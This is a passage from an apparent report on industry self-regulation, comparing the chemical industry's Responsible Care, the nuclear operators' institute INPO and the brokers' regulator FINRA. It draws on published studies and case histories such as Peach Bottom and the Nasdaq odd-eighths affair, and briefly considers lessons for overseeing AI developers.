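Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, looked for influences on membership that were unrelated to pollution at the plant they were examining. Such influences exist because a firm usually joins as a whole, so conditions at one plant can bring the firm's other plants into the programme. If local pressure in New Jersey forced Dow to clean up a plant there, for example, joining Responsible Care would cost Dow less, because it would have to do some of the work anyway. If Dow then joined, its Louisiana plant would become a member's plant too,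 although nothing in Louisiana had changed. They used these influences to predict membership, a technique known as instrumental variables, and so estimated the effect of membership on a plant's pollution separately from the reasons for joining. They also used the membership of firms that had belonged to the association before 1989, when it provided lobbying and other services but did not yet include an environmental code.

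The final version of their study, published in 2013, covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with statistically similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so this increase amounted to losing nearly four years of progress.

The exact figure is less certain than its decimal point suggests. In an earlier version, with 2,735 plants and with air pollution measured per employee, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found an effect between a 2% reduction and a 12% increase, which is compatible with no effect. Their method also assumes that plants in the same firm don't learn from one another. That would be false if, for example, engineers at a Louisiana plant copied what worked at the firm's New Jersey plant. The assumption passed the usual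 statistical tests, but such tests cannot prove it. Neither version found an average reduction in pollution, even though both allowed for the possibility that firms with harder problems were more likely to join.

King and Lenox plausibly suggest that a promise to pollute less could lead a firm to pollute more because membership worked like insurance. A member facing a lawsuit could argue that it had followed accepted practice, and after an accident it could point to the programme as proof of good intentions. With less to fear from campaigners and courts, it had less reason to spend money on pollution control.

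The record on accidents is better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, applied a similar method to 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership improved safety. This is important evidence in the programme's favour, since an accident led to its creation. The result also fits the firms' incentives, because an explosion gets into the newspapers and hurts every firm in the industry, while routine emissions rarely do either. If members worked hardest to prevent what would damage their reputation, one would expect explosions to fall without a reduction in emissions.

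### Expulsion and outside checks

Gunningham (1994) identified collective action problems in Responsible Care's design early on. His report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, *Policing Pollution*, argued for co-regulation with third-party oversight. King and Lenox similarly concluded from their data that an industry programme probably needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". They contrasted Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's stricter institute, which was backed by a government regulator.

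An association can be stricter if its members want it to be, as the chemical distributors' association shows. Distributors, which buy from manufacturers and sell to other businesses, started their own programme in 1991. According to Nash, their association suspended several companies that missed the first deadline for reporting on themselves. In 1995 it ended the memberships of three companies that refused to submit their environmental policies to an outside verifier, and it ended nine more after introducing compulsory on-site audits in 1998.

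| | Responsible Care, to 2000 | Distributors' programme, to 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside verification | Optional from 1994 | Compulsory from 1994 for written policies, and from 1998 on site |
| Who verified | A team of industry managers and selected outsiders, run by a consultant | Independent firms |
| Expulsions | None | At least 12 |
| Results made public | No | No |

The distributors had practical reasons to support a common audit and were not necessarily more virtuous than the manufacturers. Responsible Care required manufacturers to audit their distributors, who were tired of each manufacturer using a different checklist. A single audit that every manufacturer would accept saved them trouble. A distributor that failed it could also lose business, a much more immediate threat than a decline in the industry's reputation. Nash concluded that codes may work best when large companies enforce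 them on the firms they trade with. But expelling members does not necessarily reduce harm, and she called for research into whether programmes with stronger monitoring and penalties produced better environmental results.

The manufacturers' association tightened its rules slowly. In 1996 it gave members until the end of 1999 to adopt all the codes, and began giving a board committee the names of companies that were behind. Some reportedly resigned under the pressure. In 2000 it decided to rank its 191 member companies on parts of their performance and share the ranking among them. By then about half had completed the optional verification. The verifiers checked whether a company had, for example, a written plan for a transport accident, but not whether the plan would work. The company owned their report and decided who could read it, so it could withhold a bad result.

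Larger changes came after the research on pollution. The association responded to Lenox's findings in the Duke Chronicle's October 2002 article *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a compulsory security programme now included third-party verification. From 2005 every member had to obtain independent certification. Andrew King, writing for the Tuck School of Business in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's work with a direct role in improving the programme. If so, outsiders could use the pollution records both to measure the programme and to embarrass the association into changing it.

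The American Chemistry Council's own statistics are weak evidence of what certification achieved. In *Celebrating 30 Years of Responsible Care*, the association stated that member companies were almost three times safer than the chemical industry overall. Members are also larger than most chemical firms, however, and the figure does not separate the effect of the programme from the kind of company that joins. The pollution figures are less favourable and just as hard to interpret. *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reported that members' hazardous air pollutants had risen by 2% since 2017, while the number of plants reporting them had risen by 14%. The 2025 edition reported a 6% reduction since 2017. Nearly 1,200 plants were subject to third-party audits in both years. Measuring the effect of the audits would require comparing members with similar non-members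 before and after certification became compulsory, as the earlier studies did for membership itself.

### What the programme did for the industry's reputation

The best defence of the original programme is that it did what the industry needed. Barnett and King examined 92 accidents that caused injury or death at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, and measured how the share prices of other firms with chemical operations changed. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. Their sample contained 735 firms.

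Share prices move for many reasons, so they first estimated how each firm's shares normally moved with the stock market. They then measured the harm from an accident as how far the firm's return over the following days fell below the return predicted from that relationship. For example, if the market rose by 1% and a firm whose shares usually matched it fell by 0.1%, the harm was 1.1 percentage points.

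| Period | Typical loss to other firms in the same line of business after an average accident |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal (1980–1984) | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care (1985–1989) | About 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began (1990–2000) | Negligible |

After Bhopal, investors treated one firm's accident as bad news for the others, but after 1989 they largely stopped. Barnett and King tested whether investors had simply forgotten Bhopal by adding the time since the disaster to their analysis, and found that it did not explain the change. They also found that the improvement came from accidents at members' plants. When a member had an accident, other firms suffered less than they would have before the programme, whether or not they were members themselves.

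Members were therefore paying for a benefit that every chemical firm received, which should have encouraged free riding, yet the programme survived. Very large companies may have had so much to lose from the industry's bad name that it was worth paying for everyone. Barnett and King don't claim to have settled the matter, and they acknowledge that their analysis accounts for only 1 to 2% of the variation in share prices. Most movements in a company's share price have nothing to do with another company's accident, so the low figure weakens their findings less than it might seem to.

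Barnett and King think the programme worked mainly through communication. Members gave thousands of plant tours, told neighbours about hazards in advance and helped each other respond quickly when something went wrong, while the association spent millions on advertising. After touring an Exxon plant, one city manager said he no longer had his earlier fears because he had learned about its safety precautions and its monitoring of air and water. They did not measure how much members communicated, so this explanation rests on reports from the time. But it would explain how the programme could protect share prices without reducing pollution.

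Reassurance of this kind isn't necessarily deceptive. If people had come to fear every chemical plant as a potential Bhopal, then showing them the precautions at a well-run one made their beliefs more accurate. Members also seem to have had fewer accidents, so investors may have been right to worry less. But a tour of a badly run plant might have been just as reassuring. The city manager could see that Exxon monitored its emissions, but he couldn't tell from a tour whether they were falling faster than a non-member's.

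Public trust is a poor measure of a programme like this one. If one industry spent $10 million on equipment that removes an invisible pollutant and another spent the same amount on open days and television advertisements, the second would probably do better in an opinion poll, although only the first would have made anyone safer. Fishermen who agree to catch less suffer directly if the agreement fails and the fish run out, but as King and Lenox observe, chemical companies suffered from pollution only when it damaged their reputation.

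Researchers could evaluate Responsible Care without relying on trust because the law required members and non-members to report the same figures, and had done so since before the programme began. The plants reported those figures themselves, but the industry did not choose which chemicals to count or whether to publish the results. King and Lenox remark that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

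## The nuclear operators' institute founded after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. By the end of that year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that inspects and grades its members' plants. INPO is much stricter than Responsible Care, and people who think an industry can police itself often cite it as proof. But it works alongside a powerful government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and keeps its grades secret, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much of the industry's improvement is due to INPO.

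### Why one accident threatened every utility

President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the accident. The commission called for strict government standards but warned that a plant could meet every regulation and still be unsafe. So it said the industry must also "set and police its own standards of excellence", with independent evaluations and a system for sharing what each plant learned from its mishaps. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) two months after the commission reported.

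Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the main account of what followed. Officials told him that before the accident each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Many ran their reactors much as they ran coal-fired power stations, with little sense that the risks were different. After Three Mile Island they saw that they were "hostages of each other", because a badly run plant anywhere could turn the public and the government against all of them. Rees found that the utilities were also motivated by the hope of escaping stricter regulation by the NRC.

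The utilities had a financial stake in each other's safety even before the accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that a 1975 change to federal law made operators share the cost of any very large accident, though they would pay only after it had happened. That threat was apparently too remote to make them inspect one another.

A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence emerged about how both had behaved. Other plant owners pressed for a settlement, and the case ended abruptly.

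### Inspections, grades and the chief executives' meeting

The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill wanted oil companies to set up a body like INPO. A chapter of its report, *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), describes how INPO worked at the time. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were utility employees on loan for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and up to two more writing its report. Inspectors watched operators handle emergencies in a simulator, and they asked how managers dealt with problems instead of working through a checklist.

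INPO then gave the plant a grade from 1 (best) to 5. The NRC checks whether a plant complies with federal rules, while INPO grades it against a higher standard that the industry helps to write. INPO pays salaries comparable to the industry's, so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, a little under $1 million per reactor.

The utilities' chief executives meet every year. At the time of the commission's report, INPO's president would take the 26 of them into a private room and tell them every site's grade. About 40% of sites received a 1, another 40 to 50% a 2, and most of the rest a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain why immediately. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. Executives had reason to listen closely to each other's explanations, since the next accident would hurt them all. They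 sometimes lent staff to a struggling plant.

Utilities also pay less to insure plants with good grades. Their insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), is a mutual that they own, and it covers damage to their plants and the cost of buying power when a plant is out of action. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and by 2011 none had tried. The premiums reduce free riding because each utility pays for its own poor grades, whereas the harm from lost public trust is spread across the industry.

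INPO's formal penalties are modest. According to its chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), INPO can bypass a company's chief executive and appeal to the board of directors, and as a last resort it can suspend the company's membership. If INPO learns that a plant has broken a federal rule and the utility doesn't report it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out. The NRC can fine the company, shut the plant or revoke its licence. Rees and Neil Gunningham, whose criticism of Responsible Care was discussed earlier, have argued that INPO's authority depends on a continuing threat of more regulation.

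INPO had 22 members at the start of 2025, and it expected to borrow about 650 people from the industry for short assignments that year. Since 2021 it has alternated full reviews with smaller visits, which have a basic team of four people, with more added for plants with known weaknesses. This uses scarce experts sensibly as long as INPO knows which plants are weak.

### Peach Bottom

INPO established its reputation at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The case also shows how long a company can ignore its peers. The best record is a January 1988 letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, to the utility's board. Philadelphia Electric's president, John Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC.

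| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds declining performance and tells the company's top two executives |
| December 1985 | INPO returns early and gives the plant a 5 |
| June 1986 | The NRC fines the company $200,000 |
| October 1986 | INPO finds some improvement and gives the plant a 4 |
| March 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut down |
| September 1987 | INPO gives the plant a 5 again |
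| January 1988 | INPO's president writes to the board |
| April 1989 | The NRC votes to allow a restart |

INPO recognised the problem early. After its 1984 inspection, it told the executives that supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work and that plant managers feared head office would overrule them if they were strict. In January 1986 Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and followed up with more letters and a private meeting. The company drew up improvement programmes and reorganised its management, but Pate thought its leaders remained defensive and never accepted that head office was at fault.

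For more than two years INPO took its complaints mainly to the executives responsible for the problem. The link to insurance did not help much either. The company had told INPO in November 1984 to send NEIL every evaluation of its plants, so the insurer could have read about Peach Bottom throughout this period. *Changing Business as Usual* says a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom kept running for over a year after its first 5.

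The government regulator, the NRC, had not solved the problem either. It imposed its 1986 fine for a series of operator errors and criticised the operators' complacency. Its chairman met the chief executive privately that November. Neither body seems to have discovered that operators were sleeping on duty. Late in 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to make the shifts more professional. They complained to management without result, then told the NRC. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) records that the NRC confirmed that operators had slept and had sometimes left the control room area unattended. The NRC ordered the shutdown on 31 March 1987. *Changing Business as Usual* credits INPO's concerns with prompting the order, but Pate himself credited the engineers.

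The company later interviewed people who had worked at the plant. Some described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one time when everyone there was asleep.

The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including repairs and replacement power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. Over two years that averages more than $300,000 a day, which is more than the entire 1986 fine. The company also needed the NRC's permission to restart, and the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) lists the failures of corporate management among the issues behind the shutdown order, so the company could no longer treat INPO's criticism of its head office as advice it could ignore.

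INPO used this opportunity to go to the board. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of directors that the company's recovery plan might satisfy the NRC, but any improvement was unlikely to last because head office had not changed. In September the NRC's chairman gave the executives what his spokesman called "the strongest tongue-lashing I've ever heard him give", as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported. Even so, when INPO's inspectors presented their findings in October, the chief executive asked why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December the company at first refused to show INPO the interviews from its internal investigation.

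Pate's letter to the board called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He mainly blamed head office, and noted that the company had removed operators and plant managers from their jobs but had apparently held nobody at head office accountable. He asked the company to send copies to every director, the plant's co-owners, NEIL and the NRC's leaders. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes INPO as having leaked damning information to the NRC, but here INPO openly asked the company to give the NRC the letter. Austin did so on 29 January. He resigned on 3 February, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019), and other senior executives also lost their jobs.

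INPO had traced Peach Bottom's problems to the company's management more than two years before the shutdown, but its criticism had little effect until the NRC closed the plant. The NRC might then have accepted a recovery plan that left the company's head office largely unchanged if INPO had not objected.

### How far performance improved

American reactors produced a little under 60% of their maximum possible output in 1980, about two thirds in 1990 and nearly 90% in 2000. INPO now puts the median plant above 93% on a similar measure. In the early 1980s a typical reactor shut down unexpectedly several times a year, whereas most now go a year without an emergency shutdown. INPO also reports that safety systems have become more reliable, but gives no figure. However, emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows, and INPO admits that its target of halving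 serious equipment and operating failures from their 2021 level is proving hard to reach.

These are large improvements, but nobody can say how much of them INPO caused. Every company licensed to run an American nuclear plant has belonged to INPO throughout, so its members can't be compared with non-members, as King and Lenox did for Responsible Care in the chemical industry. Other changes could also have contributed. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. From the 1990s many utilities had to sell power in competitive markets, which gave them a stronger reason to keep their reactors running. Owners also closed some of their worst plants, which raised the average. INPO probably helped, since it spread what one plant had learned to all the others.

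High output is also an imperfect measure of safety. Good maintenance prevents breakdowns, so a safe plant usually runs well. But a company can keep output high for a time by putting off an inspection that would require a shutdown.

### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Water containing boric acid had leaked through a crack and eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the reactor's high-pressure cooling water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have begun to lose this water, and the plant would have depended on its emergency systems to prevent a meltdown.

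The corrosion had been under way for years, and workers had seen rust-coloured deposits on the lid in 2000. INPO's regular visits had not revealed the hole, and the NRC had thought Davis-Besse was performing well. In late 2001 the NRC considered ordering the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, because similar reactors had developed cracks, but it let the plant run until February. Later reviews by the NRC, Congress's auditors and the plant's owner all concluded that the plant and the NRC could have prevented the damage by following their own procedures.

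Davis-Besse is evidence against relying on INPO, but also against assuming that a government regulator will catch what an industry body misses. Two sets of inspectors provide much less protection if both trust the same good reputation. They may also share a method. The NRC had sent a team to assess Davis-Besse's management in 1984, not long before a series of equipment failures and operator errors disabled the system that supplies water to its steam generators. The NRC then switched to inspections that also examined the equipment, according to the GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors. INPO made a similar correction after the 2002 discovery. In 2003 it began sending specialists to look for leaks and corrosion in the cooling systems of reactors like Davis-Besse.

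### The price of secrecy

INPO does not publish its grades or its inspection reports. It told the GAO that people would be less candid with inspectors if their words might become public, and that a company facing public criticism would aim to meet the rules rather than exceed them. This argument has some force, because INPO depends on operators admitting mistakes to visitors from other companies, and a plant manager whose admissions might appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit would have good reason to say less.

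This candour has drawbacks for the public. INPO's warnings to the industry about faults that might affect more than one plant are also confidential. The NRC publishes its own warnings, but the GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC had decided not to issue one because INPO had already told the utilities. In one of these cases, badly adjusted relief valves at three plants could have disabled safety systems. The GAO recommended that the NRC publish such warnings whether or not INPO had sent its own.

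The NRC's inspectors must read INPO's reports on their plants but may not keep copies. The GAO found no sign that the NRC was using the reports in place of its own inspections. The NRC had come closer to doing so in the early 1980s, when it cut one type of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. A regulator can save money this way, but the public then gets a secret inspection instead of one by an agency that answers to Congress.

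A campaign group founded by Ralph Nader fought for nine years to get INPO's reports under the Freedom of Information Act. It lost in 1993, when the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Rees could write his book largely because the Tennessee Valley Authority, which runs nuclear plants, is a federal agency and had to release the INPO documents in its files.

Some of the industry's own leaders wanted more openness. A report that the utilities commissioned in 1985 recommended naming the plants that excelled and those that needed special attention. The utilities accepted all its recommendations except this one. In 1992 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, also said that the industry should publicly identify plants that persistently did badly.

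Publishing the grades while keeping interviews and detailed findings confidential looks like a reasonable compromise. Operators could still speak freely, and local residents would know if their plant had received a 4. Managers would fight harder over a grade that voters and investors could see, and inspectors might become reluctant to give a bad one. But at Peach Bottom, secrecy protected executives who were ignoring the inspectors. If the 5 had been public in January 1986, the directors would have found it hard not to ask about it.

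### Conditions that other industries lack

INPO had an unusually favourable industry to work with. It has always had few enough members for their chief executives to meet in one room. In 1979 most were local monopolies with prices set by state governments, so a utility in Ohio could help one in Pennsylvania, or let its engineers visit a plant, without losing customers. Their reactors were also similar enough for one plant's mistake to be a useful warning to others. Utilities have kept sharing safety information even where they now compete to sell power, so competition doesn't necessarily end such cooperation, but they had been cooperating for years before that competition began.

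The Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* pointed out that oil companies use more varied technology than regulated utilities, worry more about exposing trade secrets and face greater antitrust risks. The Deepwater Horizon commission still thought they could adapt INPO's model, as long as they kept the new body separate from their lobbying association, the American Petroleum Institute. INPO does not campaign for nuclear power, because it thinks this would damage its credibility.

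Debates on AI also often refer to nuclear safety. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that work on domestic safety regulation often draws on nuclear power and is fairly optimistic about adapting its methods. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) compares AI with nuclear power stations rather than with nuclear weapons, the more familiar comparison, but acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear than those of a meltdown.

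*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* draws most directly on INPO. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the research. He wants AI developers to start policing one another before a disaster, rather than after one as the utilities did. He sees the beginnings of this in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but thinks it has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO.

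Trout adds that even developers with the best intentions would benefit from checking one another. Suppose that each developer has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe and releasing it. If ten developers decide independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

A visiting team from other companies might catch the error, though less reliably if all the companies made the same assumptions.

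The leading AI developers are also few enough for their chief executives to meet in one room. But the companies compete for the same customers and staff, and an engineer who inspected a rival's latest model could learn things worth a lot of money. Permanent inspectors with no ties to a competitor would reduce this problem, though their expertise would be somewhat less up to date. Peer pressure would not be enough if a developer behaved like Philadelphia Electric, so somebody would need the power to stop it from running the model until it had dealt with the inspectors' findings.

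## The stockbrokers' private regulator under government supervision

INPO can criticise and embarrass a utility, but only the NRC can close its plant. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by their industry, has more power. It can fine a firm or expel it, and an expelled firm can no longer trade with the public. FINRA's authority comes from Congress, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. In 2026 AI companies took FINRA as the model for a standards body of their own.

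### Why brokers have to join

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and left stock exchanges to discipline their own members under its supervision. Many dealers traded with one another by telephone instead of on an exchange, so Congress passed the Maloney Act in 1938, which allowed them to form associations with similar duties. In 1939 they formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD).

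At first, dealers could legally stay out of the NASD, but few could afford to because members could refuse outsiders the discounts they gave each other. Since 1983, the law has required almost every firm that trades securities with the public to join. The NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 and became FINRA.

Compulsory membership prevents the free riding and adverse selection that can weaken a voluntary programme such as Responsible Care. However, customers cannot judge a firm's quality by its membership, because even the worst brokers must belong.

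### From writing rules to expelling firms

FINRA writes detailed rules for brokers, nearly all of which need the SEC's approval. It must also file changes to its fees with the SEC, which publishes them for comment. FINRA checks whether firms comply with the rules. According to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026), it carried out 970 routine examinations of firms in 2025 and worked on more than 6,500 other examinations and investigations, each prompted by a specific cause. Its computers process about 885 billion orders, trades and other market events on an average day.

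InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026) describes the case of Eric Smith, who controlled a company that owned a small brokerage and directed its brokers to sell bonds using documents he had prepared. The documents for the last offering, in which four investors put $130,000, contained false or misleading statements. After a routine examination and investors' complaints brought this to light, FINRA charged Smith with fraud, ordered him to repay the $130,000 and barred him from working with any member firm.

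People in Smith's position can appeal. A hearing panel decides the case first, and FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, which has members from inside and outside the industry, can review its decision. The SEC can then uphold or overturn the result, and a federal appeals court can review the SEC's decision. The SEC upheld the order against Smith, and he lost again in court in June 2026.

| FINRA in 2025 | |
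|---|---|
| Member firms | About 3,200 |
| Registered individuals | About 630,000 |
| Staff at the end of the year | About 3,700, down from 4,200 |
| Fines | $74.2 million |
| Repayments to customers ordered | $17.1 million |
| Individuals barred | 187 |
| Individuals suspended | 235 |
| Firms suspended | 4 |
| Firms expelled | 1 |

FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* puts its operating expenses at $1.224 billion. Most of the money comes from fees based on firms' revenue, trading and number of brokers. FINRA leaves fines out of its operating budget and does not consider them when setting staff pay, so its employees have no financial reason to punish firms unfairly. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* shows that it spent the fines mainly on improving its computer systems and training staff and brokers.

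FINRA barred about 3 in every 10,000 registered people in 2025. This low rate could mean that the threat of a ban keeps brokers honest, or that FINRA misses or tolerates a lot of wrongdoing. We can't tell which from the number of penalties, but two studies, one on dealers' prices and the other on brokers' careers, give a better idea.

### The missing eighths

In the early 1990s the NASD owned Nasdaq, the country's second-largest stock market, and was also its main regulator. Nasdaq dealers called market makers posted a price at which they would buy each stock they handled and a higher price at which they would sell it. They earned money from the gap. Prices mostly moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents.

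William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994). If dealers set prices independently, odd eighths such as $20⅛ and $20⅜ should appear about as often as even ones such as $20¼. For 70 of the 100 stocks, odd eighths hardly ever appeared.

This cost investors money. If every dealer quotes in even eighths, which are quarters of a dollar, the best buying price and the best selling price must be at least 25 cents apart. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them again would lose at least $250, compared with $125 if the gap were one eighth. Christie and Schultz suggested that the dealers were tacitly colluding to keep the gap wide.

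Price data could raise this suspicion but not confirm it. The SEC, which could demand evidence, opened an investigation in late 1994, took testimony from traders and reviewed thousands of hours of their recorded telephone calls. Its 1996 report described a convention that traders had learned from their seniors. If dealers' own buying and selling prices for a stock were at least 75 cents apart, they quoted it only in quarters of a dollar. The convention applied to about 78% of American Nasdaq stocks priced above $10. Dealers who broke it got angry telephone calls, and some of their competitors refused to trade with them.

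The most convincing evidence that the convention was artificial is how the dealers behaved on Instinet, a private system where they traded the same stocks at prices the general public could not see. They used odd and even eighths almost equally there, and about 85% of their quotes were better than the best price on Nasdaq. Senior traders taught the convention and colleagues enforced it by telephone, so the dealers had little need for an express agreement. The Justice Department found no evidence that all of them had ever made one, and the SEC's findings were consistent with that.

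### What the association knew

The NASD had known of the problem for years. In June 1990 members of its trading committee discussed the convention, which one of them called an "ethic", and the telephone calls that enforced it. They decided to leave the matter to a traders' association. In June 1992 a senior NASD executive noted in a memo the missing odd eighths and the pressure on dealers who offered better prices, and recommended protecting those dealers from harassment. His superiors received the memo, but the NASD did not investigate. When *Forbes* magazine reported on the calls in 1993, the same executive told colleagues, "I believe this to be true."

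After Christie and Schultz's findings became public, the NASD issued denials and paid for economic research to discredit them. According to the SEC, it sometimes did preliminary work to find out the likely result before hiring an outside economist. One contract let the NASD block publication by paying $1,000. An internal memorandum said this was "[b]ecause of the negative publicity that may be generated by poor results". Selective publication of this kind makes a voluntary audit worthless as a signal.

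The NASD was slow to act partly because representatives of brokerage firms held most seats on its board, and market makers dominated the committees that mattered to them. Staff needed approval from a committee of industry members to bring a disciplinary case. The NASD also wanted Nasdaq to succeed as a business. It worried that wide gaps between buying and selling prices would drive companies to the New York Stock Exchange, but treated the gaps more as a commercial problem than as a possible offence against investors.

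The NASD was strict with firms that market makers disliked. Some small brokerages used an automatic system for small orders, which forced market makers to trade at their posted prices, and the NASD put substantial resources into finding violations by these brokerages. When the same firms filed several thousand complaints in 1994 that market makers had refused to honour their quotes, a committee dismissed most of them for reasons the rules did not allow. From 1991 to 1994 the NASD brought only six cases for this offence against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange. It brought 13 in 1995, once it knew the SEC was concerned.

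The SEC censured the NASD, which neither admitted nor denied the findings, and required a long list of changes:

- People from outside the industry gained a majority on the board.
- Separate subsidiaries took over regulating brokers and running Nasdaq.
- Committees of industry members lost their veto over disciplinary cases.
- Legally trained hearing officers began presiding over hearings, although industry members still made up most of each panel.
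- The NASD undertook to keep a record of each order from receipt to completion, so that investigators could reconstruct what dealers had done.

The NASD also committed $100 million over five years to surveillance and enforcement. The SEC had already temporarily approved the division of powers between the subsidiaries in April 1996, a day after the NASD filed the proposal, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing and Order Granting Temporary Accelerated Approval* (1996). Between 2000 and 2006 the NASD sold its entire stake in Nasdaq. The sale removed the conflict between owning a market and policing it, and the proceeds still make up most of FINRA's financial reserves.

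The SEC acknowledged that it was also responsible for overseeing the market. It had supervised the NASD since 1939, and one trader with 35 years' experience testified that the convention was older than his career. Government supervision can therefore go unused for decades if nobody draws attention to the problem. In this case outsiders did so, using price data that the industry could not hide. Dealers began to change their behaviour before the SEC had punished anybody. Before May 1994 they kept their own buying and selling prices less than 75 cents apart for about 12% of the stocks above $10, which the convention allowed them to quote in odd eighths. By July 1995 the figure was 22%.

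### Misconduct that does not end a career

The best evidence on brokers' conduct also comes from outside researchers using public records. FINRA runs a free database, BrokerCheck, where customers can look up a broker's employment and disciplinary history. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used it to follow the roughly 1.2 million financial advisers registered at some point between 2005 and 2015. Their measure of misconduct included regulatory penalties, settled customer complaints, and dismissals over alleged wrongdoing.

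About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of these were repeat offenders. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those who did found another job in the industry within a year. About 72 of every 100 advisers caught therefore either kept their jobs or soon joined another firm.

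The firms that hired them tended to employ more past offenders already. Misconduct was also more common in counties with many elderly people and few graduates, and Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialise in customers who are unlikely to check. A public record helps only the customers who read it, and they are probably already the hardest to cheat.

These figures don't show that FINRA fails to deter misconduct, because there is no comparable group of American brokers outside its control, and the 7% might be much higher without it. Some firms also settle because they would rather pay a customer than argue, so not every adviser with a record did something wrong. But the pattern of repeat offending suggests that the threat of losing a job is too weak to deter a minority of advisers, because other firms will hire them. An official ban applies to every firm at once, but FINRA imposes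 few of them.

### Whether FINRA is too close to its members

Critics of self-regulation expect the members to capture the regulator, as the market makers did at the NASD. FINRA's rules now require its board to have more public members than industry members. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes a remaining worry about "composition drift", in which the public members develop their own conflicts of interest.

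Recent figures give critics some support. FINRA brought 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down 22% from 552 in 2024, according to a law firm's count in InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). The number has been falling for a decade. FINRA lost about 500 staff in 2025, and its accounts for that year include $150 million in rebates to member firms, about twice what it collected in fines. Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead* reports that FINRA also seems open to making it easier for firms to earn credit for cooperating.

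These changes may have innocent explanations. FINRA attributes the staff cuts to a drive for efficiency and the rebates to higher fee income than expected. It has also expanded a programme that lets firms fix problems informally, which would reduce formal cases without necessarily letting anyone off. The total value of fines rose in 2025. InvestmentNews describes the decline as part of a wider retreat from regulation under President Trump, so the government's preferences may explain as much of it as the brokers' influence does.

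A second complaint is that the public has little control over such a powerful organisation. FINRA is not a government agency, so the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to it. In reply, FINRA points out that the SEC examines its budget, governance, pay and regulatory work, and that Congress's auditors review how well the SEC does this. FINRA also publishes its accounts and most of its penalties, whereas INPO keeps even its grades secret. Still, voters can influence FINRA only through the SEC and Congress, and the Nasdaq affair showed how long the SEC could overlook a problem.

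### The challenge in court

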